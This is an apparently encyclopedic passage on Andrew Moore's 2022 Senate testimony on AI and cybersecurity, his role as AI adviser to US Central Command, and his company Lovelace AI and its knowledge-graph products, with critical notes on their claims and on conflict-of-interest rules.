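In June 2021 Moore also joined the federal task force on the National AI Research Resource. MediaPost's *Google Cloud Chief Joins Federal Task Force Researching AI* described the task force's job as giving Congress a road map for shared research infrastructure. The infrastructure was meant to give computing power and data to university researchers who could not afford what the large companies had. In January 2023 the task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years, and the National Science Foundation began a pilot a year later.

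### Senate testimony, May 3, 2022

Moore's testimony to the cybersecurity subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee is the fullest record of his own views from these years. He appeared as a Google vice president, alongside Horvitz and Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Senator Joe Manchin, the chairman, asked for concrete examples.

Moore gave what he called a hypothetical example of a lone drone attacking a battle fleet with far more firepower, according to the transcript of the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on Artificial Intelligence Applications to Operations in Cyberspace* (2022). If the drone could search a trillion possible trajectories in a second, including approaches out of the sun or behind a flock of seagulls, he explained, the fleet would face its worst case out of a trillion. For example,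 if the fleet's defenses failed against only one path in a billion, a drone flying at random would almost certainly be destroyed, but one that checked a trillion paths would find about a thousand that worked. The example assumes that the drone can predict how the fleet will react, and errors in that prediction would make the search less reliable.

In his other example, which was already in use, the Navy flew commercial drones around its ships and sent millions of photographs to Google Cloud, where software looked for rust. When it found some, it alerted a Navy analyst, who reviewed the picture and scheduled a repair. Moore (2022) wrote in *Statement of Dr. Andrew Moore* that the software identified corrosion with confidence scores above 90 percent and very few false positives, and that it saved thousands of hours a year. But a confidence score is the software's own estimate of how likely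 it is to be right, and Moore did not state how much corrosion it missed.

He then made three recommendations to the Defense Department. The first was to use AI to detect attacks on its networks. Software can check traffic against known threats far faster than people can, for instance by flagging a computer that tries to reach a known malicious site. To detect new kinds of attack, the software has to learn what normal activity looks like and flag departures from it. The same approach can catch an insider with a valid password who starts behaving strangely. Moore's program for detecting epidemics had similarly looked for unusual groups of patients.

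False alarms were also a problem for software that detects cyberattacks. If a network records ten million events a day, ten of them hostile, and the software wrongly flags one harmless event in a thousand, analysts receive about 10,000 false alarms and at most ten real ones. Horvitz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity*, cited a survey in which 51 percent of security managers felt that the volume of alerts overwhelmed their teams, which spent 27 percent of their time on false positives.

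Moore's second recommendation was to combine data that different offices kept separately. He described one database that tracks shipping containers, another that lists their contents, and a third that identifies the materials in each product. None of them would look alarming alone, but together they might show that products made with the same metal alloy were all heading for one country through different ports. At the hearing, he recommended knowledge graphs for this purpose and warned that the obstacles were partly social, because people had to agree to share what they knew.

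The third was to train people inside the armed services to build their own response to a threat. Moore wanted a team to assemble within about an hour and have a working system in less than a day. His nightmare was that the government would discover a problem and then start looking for a contractor. At Google, he wrote, engineers had to have a patch in place within 24 hours of discovering a threat and a permanent solution within two weeks. He insisted that this was "not a procurement issue", but the department would still have to buy the tools. The ones he named came from his own division, including Google's Vertex AI, which he wrote needed nearly 80 percent fewer lines of code to train a custom model.

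He also warned that opponents would learn from the defense. Carnegie Mellon's poker program, which had beaten professionals, showed how a machine could act without revealing its plans. A poker player has to bluff sometimes, because otherwise every large bet reveals a strong hand, but bluffing too often encourages opponents to call. If the bet equals the pot, one bet in three should be a bluff. The opponent then risks one pot to win two, so calling and folding have the same average result. Moore argued that in network defense too, the most obvious move can be the wrong one when the other side is watching.

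Asked where the United States stood, Moore answered, "We are ahead. We are losing ground." He worried most about organization, because automation on this scale means changing how institutions work. Lohn agreed that the country led and that China was gaining. Horvitz also put the United States first in science, but said discoveries now spread around the world "like lightning." Horvitz gave most of the country a D, or perhaps a C minus, for its use of AI relative to the technology's potential. Lohn thought that grade was too harsh for the Pentagon, and Moore gave no grade.

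Moore welcomed the Pentagon's new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), set up that year to coordinate AI across the department. He feared its head would not get enough support from the government or the center of the department to change how people worked. "You cannot just magic AI on top of existing systems," he said. The first head, Craig Martell, came from the ride-hailing company Lyft and admitted he did not yet know how to get things done in the job, according to Breaking Defense's *Google exec pushes lawmakers to support Pentagon’s AI efforts*. The budget request for 2023 included about $384 million for the office's projects.

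The department was a customer of Moore's employer when he advised it on cloud computing. He told the senators that it should build its systems "not on my cloud, necessarily, but on a secure cloud". He said thousands of old machines with different operating systems are hard to keep patched, whereas a cloud company can update standard equipment constantly. Horvitz, whose company also sold cloud services, gave the same advice. Lohn, who had no cloud services to sell, agreed that old systems were hard to patch, but suggested stronger protection around them, higher security standards for companies, and money to secure free software that anyone can download.

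The argument for the cloud has merit regardless of who makes it, but a failure at one supplier can expose many customers at once, a risk neither executive discussed at length. In 2023, hackers linked to China broke into Microsoft's cloud and read the email of senior US officials. Moore's written statement partly addressed this risk by recommending the use of several suppliers and making it easy to move between them.

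### The forecasts against 2025 and 2026

Moore's concern about the CDAO proved reasonable. Martell left in 2024, and his successor, Radha Plumb, left in January 2025. That August the Pentagon placed the office under its undersecretary for research and engineering, so it no longer reported directly to the deputy secretary of defense. The office lost standing, though not necessarily resources. The department later signed the 2026 agreements that brought commercial AI onto its classified networks.

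In 2022 all three witnesses had little evidence of real attacks that used advanced AI. Lohn explained that ordinary scripts already did most of an attacker's work. In *Artificial Intelligence Applications to Operations in Cyberspace* (Lohn, 2022), he expected that years of preparation by adversaries would "eventually come to fruition". Horvitz expected sophisticated groups to use AI first and others to follow quickly as the tools spread.

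Events have followed roughly that order. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about thirty organizations. A year later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, as attackers turned to cheap open models and illicitly resold access. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). This is close to what Lohn and Horvitz had expected, and it supports Moore's case for automated defense more than his warning about ingenious new methods.

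Asked about cybersecurity staff over the next ten years, Moore predicted that one person would do the work that took 10,000 people in 2022, but said the country would still need "quite an army of humans". In his written statement, he had predicted a far smaller gain, with 5,000 people doing the work of 50,000.

In the most precise forecast of the hearing, Lohn said that finding flaws and writing patches would get easier but installing the patches would remain slow, because changing software risks breaking it. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that organizations were racing to fix flaws that AI had found, and the US director of national intelligence blamed such patching for an outage at the National Security Agency.

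## Advising Central Command and founding Lovelace, from statements by the command and the company

### The post at Central Command

CENTCOM announced on April 19, 2023, three months after Moore left Google, that he would be its first adviser on AI, robotics, cloud computing and data analytics. The command had wanted more technical staff but had not advertised such a post. Schuyler Moore, the command's chief technology officer, told reporters that Andrew Moore "happened to reach out", according to Breaking Defense's *CENTCOM hires former Google Cloud exec as first-ever AI, robotics advisor*. The two are not related, DefenseScoop's *US Central Command recruits former Google Cloud leader and AI expert* noted. The regional commands had chief data officers but no designated AI experts, and Al-Monitor called CENTCOM the first of them to hire a tech industry veteran as a top adviser on AI.

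CENTCOM said Andrew Moore would advise its leaders on using AI, robotics, networks and data analysis in their missions, and help its innovation task forces. Task Force 59 was testing uncrewed boats with the Navy in Bahrain, Task Force 99 was working on drones for the Air Force, and Task Force 39 was trying out new equipment for the Army. Schuyler Moore planned to take Andrew Moore to the Middle East within a couple of months to see the command's problems for himself. She also wanted him free to suggest things nobody there had thought of.

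He was to connect this work with work elsewhere in the Pentagon. The CDAO had just restarted the Global Information Dominance Experiments, a series of exercises in sharing data at high speed, and planned four for 2023. CENTCOM led several parts of the CDAO's work on combining and analyzing data, and Schuyler Moore expected Andrew Moore to help shape the command's contribution. The wider aim was Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's plan to link the sensors and weapons of all the services through shared networks.

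There is little public evidence of what Moore's advice changed. CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* lists exercises in which CENTCOM later used AI, such as Desert Sentry and Digital Falcon Oasis, but CENTCOM does not appear to have credited him with any particular system or result. It had also adopted much of its approach before he came. At a briefing in late 2022, CENTCOM described its exercises as sprints in which units tried a technology, spent 90 days improving it, and tried it again at the next exercise.

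The end of the appointment is also undocumented. On December 1, 2023, CENTCOM (2023) announced Michael Foster as its new chief data officer, and its commander, General Michael Kurilla, named Moore as one of the advisers Foster would be joining. Moore therefore held the post for at least seven months. CENTCOM announced Schuyler Moore's departure and her successor when she left for a Navy assignment after more than two years, but it seems to have made no such announcement about Andrew Moore.

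### Tools that their users can repair

Moore's main argument in 2023 was that the people who use an AI tool on a mission should be able to build and fix it. He based this on his work at Google on software that detects money laundering. He explained in Defense One's *CENTCOM Hires AI Guru from Google* that launderers had quickly found a way around each new detection method, and he expected the command's opponents to do the same. A vendor might take three months to release a new version, but Moore wanted users to be able to fix the tool "within hours".

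Suppose a program flags ships that switch off the radio beacons that report their positions. Smugglers learn to leave the beacon on and broadcast a false position. An analyst who notices the trick could write a check that compares each reported position with a satellite photograph, and have it running by that afternoon. If only the vendor can change the program, the smugglers can use the trick until the next release.

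Quick fixes are hard to test to the standard Moore has set for automation. He told Queirós, in *A Calculated Decision*, a promotional profile of his company, that automation is responsible only where it does the right thing 99.99 percent of the time. To be 95 percent confident that a program fails less than once in 10,000 cases, a tester needs about 30,000 trials in a row without a failure. A team with enough examples can run that many in an afternoon, but nobody has 30,000 confirmed cases of a smuggling trick discovered that morning. A quick fix is therefore easier to justify when the program only suggests which ships to look at, because a missed or mistaken suggestion does less harm than a mistaken attack. Local repairs also tend to make copies of the same tool differ, until two units get different answers about the same ship.

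Moore cited Project Maven, the drone-imagery program that Google had left after its staff protested, as a model of the right approach. He called it "a dramatic step forward" in giving power to people close to the mission. He also said he had done some work on Maven. Defense One did not report when or for whom, so the remark does not show whether he was involved in Google's contract.

He also saw a diplomatic purpose. Several Middle Eastern countries were trying out AI, and he thought the United States was competing there indirectly with China. By showing that AI could bring a return while respecting democratic values, the United States could offer these countries an alternative to China's way of using it.

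### Who makes the decision

In a joint interview with Fox News, Moore and Schuyler Moore said that the military wanted AI to inform people's decisions. She said, "Help us make a better decision, don't make the decision for us." Their example was the search for illegal weapons shipments around Iran. Software would learn what normal shipping looked like and pick out vessels that deviated from it. It would then go through thousands of hours of video from uncrewed boats, and analysts would have the results in about 45 minutes.

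Moore added that he had never heard anyone in the US military suggest that autonomous weapons would be a good idea. That may be true of his own conversations, but a Pentagon directive revised three months earlier allows such weapons if senior officials approve them and people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The NSCAI had also opposed a global ban on them while Moore was a commissioner.

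The command was using AI for targeting as well as cargo inspections. In May 2023 CENTCOM's *CENTCAST Episode 11* (2023) introduced Schuyler Moore as "moving out on AI-based targeting solutions". In February 2024 she told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped the command find targets for air strikes in the region, and that people checked what the algorithms proposed. Andrew Moore's part in this work, if he had one, is not public.

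The war with Iran that began on February 28, 2026 tested the principle much more severely. Maven, by then supplied by the software company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, Newsweek reported in November 2026 in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and by late November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

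A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, although people may have had longer to decide on each, since many work at once and planners choose some targets long beforehand. But when a person approves a target from an old record without time to check its date, the data in the record largely determines the decision, and the person makes it only in name. Moore's principle is therefore too weak unless the person also has the time, evidence and authority to refuse. No public evidence connects Moore or his company with the Minab strike or with targeting in the war.

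### Lovelace's founding, money and customers

Moore founded Lovelace AI, named after the nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace, in Pittsburgh in 2023. Queirós dates the founding to January, the month Moore left Google, and Breaking Defense called him the company's founder in April. Company releases describe him as founder or sometimes co-founder, but name no other founder. In *Engineering Determinism*, the industry analyst Shimmin (2026) names Toby Smith and Matthew Houy as team members but not as founders.

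Built In Charlotte's *Lovelace AI* lists 19 employees at the company, and Pittsburgh Technology Council's *Love Lace*, a 2026 profile, reports a staff of about 20 engineers and scientists. In May 2025 Lovelace AI (2025) announced a first round of investment led by RRE Ventures but did not give the amount. Shimmin puts it at $16.2 million, while Queirós cites $17.4 million from the data company PitchBook. Moore has thanked Thomas Tull, co-chairman of the holding company TWG Global, for his early support.

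In its launch release of April 2026, Lovelace (2026) said that it worked with some of the largest public and private enterprises in the world, but it named none. The only government award it has claimed, in earlier web copy, is a Phase I award from the Air Force under the Small Business Innovation Research program, for "automated intelligence technology". Phase I pays for a short feasibility study. The Air Force paid another AI company $74,895 for one, according to Inknowvation's *Software platform for testing AI models in real-world defense environments*. Lovelace AI gave no date, amount or contract number for its award, and no published contract record is known to confirm it. Wikipedia's draft article on Moore, to which a paid editor contributed, also lists Nvidia and the Pentagon's National Security Innovation Network as partners.

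Lovelace has shifted its marketing from defense toward business. It first advertised "Carefully-designed Artificial Intelligence for National Security" and later offered software for "national security and beyond". The 2026 launch targeted large enterprises, starting with the intelligence and financial sectors.

In August 2026 Lovelace (2026) set up an advisory board to help it find uses for its technology, at first in finance, defense and other fields where mistakes are costly. Its four members are:

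- Diane Greene, the former chief executive of Google Cloud, who had announced Moore's hiring there in 2018
- H.R. McMaster, a retired Army lieutenant general and former US national security advisor
- Philip Moyer, chief executive of the educational publisher McGraw Hill and former chief executive of the video company Vimeo
- John Donovan, former chief executive of AT&T Communications and a director of the weapons maker Lockheed Martin and the security company Palo Alto Networks

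The company's advisers help with growth and strategy. It did not assign them to test its software or review how customers use it. McMaster and Donovan have defense contacts, and Greene knows Moore's work from Google.

### Joining records in a knowledge graph

Lovelace's main product, Elemental, builds knowledge graphs for AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks in several steps. It takes in tables, documents, news feeds and satellite images, identifies which records refer to the same person or thing, and links them. An agent can then query the graph instead of reading the original files. A second product, YottaGraph, is a graph of public and licensed information on companies, people, ships, aircraft and events. Customers can join it to their own data.

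Moore's example from 2022, of joining separate databases on shipping, contents and materials, shows how this works. Three invented shipments to the same country might look like this:

| Container | Port of departure | Contents | Buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Singapore | Pump housings | Orchid Marine Supply |
| B | Mumbai | Drive shafts | Orchid Marine Supplies LLC |
| C | Rotterdam | Bearing rings | O.M. Supply |

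Nothing here looks unusual, but the materials database shows that all three products contain maraging steel, a very strong alloy also used in rocket casings. In the graph, the alloy is one point, linked to the products that contain it. Each product is linked to its container, and each container to its destination and buyer. A search that follows these links from the alloy reaches the same country three times, and perhaps the same buyer.

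Whether there is one buyer depends on entity resolution, the step that decides whether different records describe the same thing. Lovelace built its own engine for this, which does more than compare text, according to Gradient Flow's *I talked to Google's former AI head about messy data*. A standard statistical method starts with the odds that two records match by chance and multiplies them by the weight of each clue. Say the starting odds are 1 to 10,000. Similar names are 500 times more common among true matches than among unrelated companies, and shared telephone numbers 2,000 times more common. If the clues are independent:

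1/10,000 × 500 × 2,000 = 100

The odds are 100 to 1 that the two records describe one company, a probability of 99 percent. But if the number belongs to an agent who registers companies for hundreds of clients, it might multiply the odds by only 5. The odds would then be 1 to 4, a probability of 20 percent. A program that doesn't account for the agent could wrongly flag a harmless supplier as a suspected arms buyer.

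A language model could easily spot the pattern if given the right records, but finding them among millions is hard. A text search for the alloy would bring up the materials list but not the shipping log, where the word never appears. A capable agent can query one database after another until it finds the connection, so the graph mainly saves it time and reading. If every office uses the same product codes and company numbers, an ordinary database query would work just as well. The graph is most useful when names don't match and nobody knows in advance how many links the search will have to follow.

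Large graphs have too many paths to follow one by one. If a point has 100,000 links, and each of its neighbors has as many, there are ten billion two-step paths. Elemental treats a question such as who an event affects most as a problem of probability, and uses randomized algorithms to find the strongest connections. Gradient Flow considers answers in under a second well worth the loss of exactness. That is probably true for a bank measuring its exposure to a sanctioned shipping company, but an investigator may have more to lose, because a smuggler tries to leave only weak connections.

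The approximation also makes Shimmin's description of the product as a "deterministic foundation" too generous. CIO's *Startup tackles knowledge graphs to improve AI accuracy* (2026) reported that Elemental uses a language model to help build the graph and ordinary code to search it. A misread document can therefore still put a false fact into the graph. Elemental records the source of each fact and the version of the graph behind each answer, so a user can trace such an error afterward. Those records would have been useful in a case like Minab, where the age of the information mattered, but only if someone had checked them before the strike.

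### The company's figures

Lovelace claims a thousandfold increase in "investigative power", a figure that appears to come from lower cost. Moore told CIO that a complex question can use tens of millions of tokens, the pieces of text that a language model processes and customers pay for, and that Elemental cuts this to around 10,000. He explained in SiliconANGLE's *Startup Lovelace targets contextual AI engine at mission-critical use cases* (2026) that with a thousandth of the tokens, a customer can afford a thousand questions instead of one. That would save money, but it would not make any single answer a thousand times better. Moore described a different gain to the Pittsburgh Technology Council, saying that the company had made AI "100 times faster" in its own benchmarking.

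The company also claims more than 99.5 percent accuracy in identifying entities. It has not explained how it measured this or on what data. If the figure means that one match in 200 is wrong, a conclusion that depends on ten independent matches has about a 5 percent chance of containing an error. The error rate would be fifty times what Moore's standard of 99.99 percent allows. Moore told SiliconANGLE that "you can't afford to have errors in your entity graph", so by his own account the accuracy needs to improve, or people need to check the important matches.

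Some of the figures for YottaGraph's scale are hard to reconcile. CIO reported that it held nearly a trillion facts and was adding about a billion a week, while the launch release already referred to trillions. At the rate CIO reported, adding another trillion would take 19 years. Moore told CIO that Palantir's infrastructure could not reason on "hundreds of thousands of new facts arriving every second", but YottaGraph's billion a week is only about 1,700 a second. He may have been thinking of customers' private data, but he offered no test of either company's product.

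No independent test of Elemental seems to have appeared. The strongest outside opinion comes from R.V. Guha of Microsoft, who told CIO that Moore's team had done clever things to make graph-building work on a large scale. He had not seen anything quite like it, but expected it to be the norm within 12 months. *Lovelace Emerges to Launch Context Engine Platform for AI Agents* says it "remains to be seen" whether YottaGraph can cope with billions of agents. Outsiders can begin checking with the company's free preview of YottaGraph for financial questions.

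The launch also made Moore the kind of vendor he warned the military about in 2023. Lovelace partly addresses his objection by installing Elemental inside customers' own systems, so they don't have to send their data elsewhere. The company has not said how much of the software customers can repair themselves.

### The adviser as founder

Moore owned a company that hoped to sell AI to the military while he advised a military command on AI. Breaking Defense reported both roles when he was appointed, but CENTCOM's own announcement did not mention the company. His work for the two also covered similar subjects. In 2023 he and Schuyler Moore discussed using AI to find weapons shipments around Iran. In 2026 he explained Elemental to CIO using the example of 500 ships passing through the Strait of Hormuz in a week, some carrying Iranian weapons, and asked which were worth boarding.

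The main conflict-of-interest rule for federal employees is a criminal law, section 208 of title 18 of the US Code. It bars an employee from taking part personally and substantially in a particular matter that would directly and predictably affect his own financial interests, unless he has a written waiver or a regulatory exemption applies. The interests of a spouse, a minor child or an organization in which he is an officer or director count as his own, according to another official's ethics agreement published by the U.S. Office of Government Ethics.

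Under this rule, an adviser in Moore's position could tell the command in general terms to connect its databases. Without a waiver or exemption, he could not help the command choose between Lovelace and a competitor, or write the requirements for a contract that Lovelace planned to bid on. Contracting rules also generally stop agencies from buying from a company that a government employee owns, though the limits are looser for part-time advisers known as special government employees.

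How far this applied to Moore depends on his legal status, which CENTCOM did not state. Section 208 covers both part-time and full-time government employees, but outside contractors fall under different and generally weaker rules. No waiver, ethics agreement or financial disclosure for him is publicly known, but this is weak evidence either way because many part-time advisers file confidentially. There is no public sign that he steered business to Lovelace or that CENTCOM ever bought its software. His directorship at the software company Dropbox, which Wikipedia dates to December 2023, would have raised the same question if he was still a government employee and the command was considering Dropbox's products.
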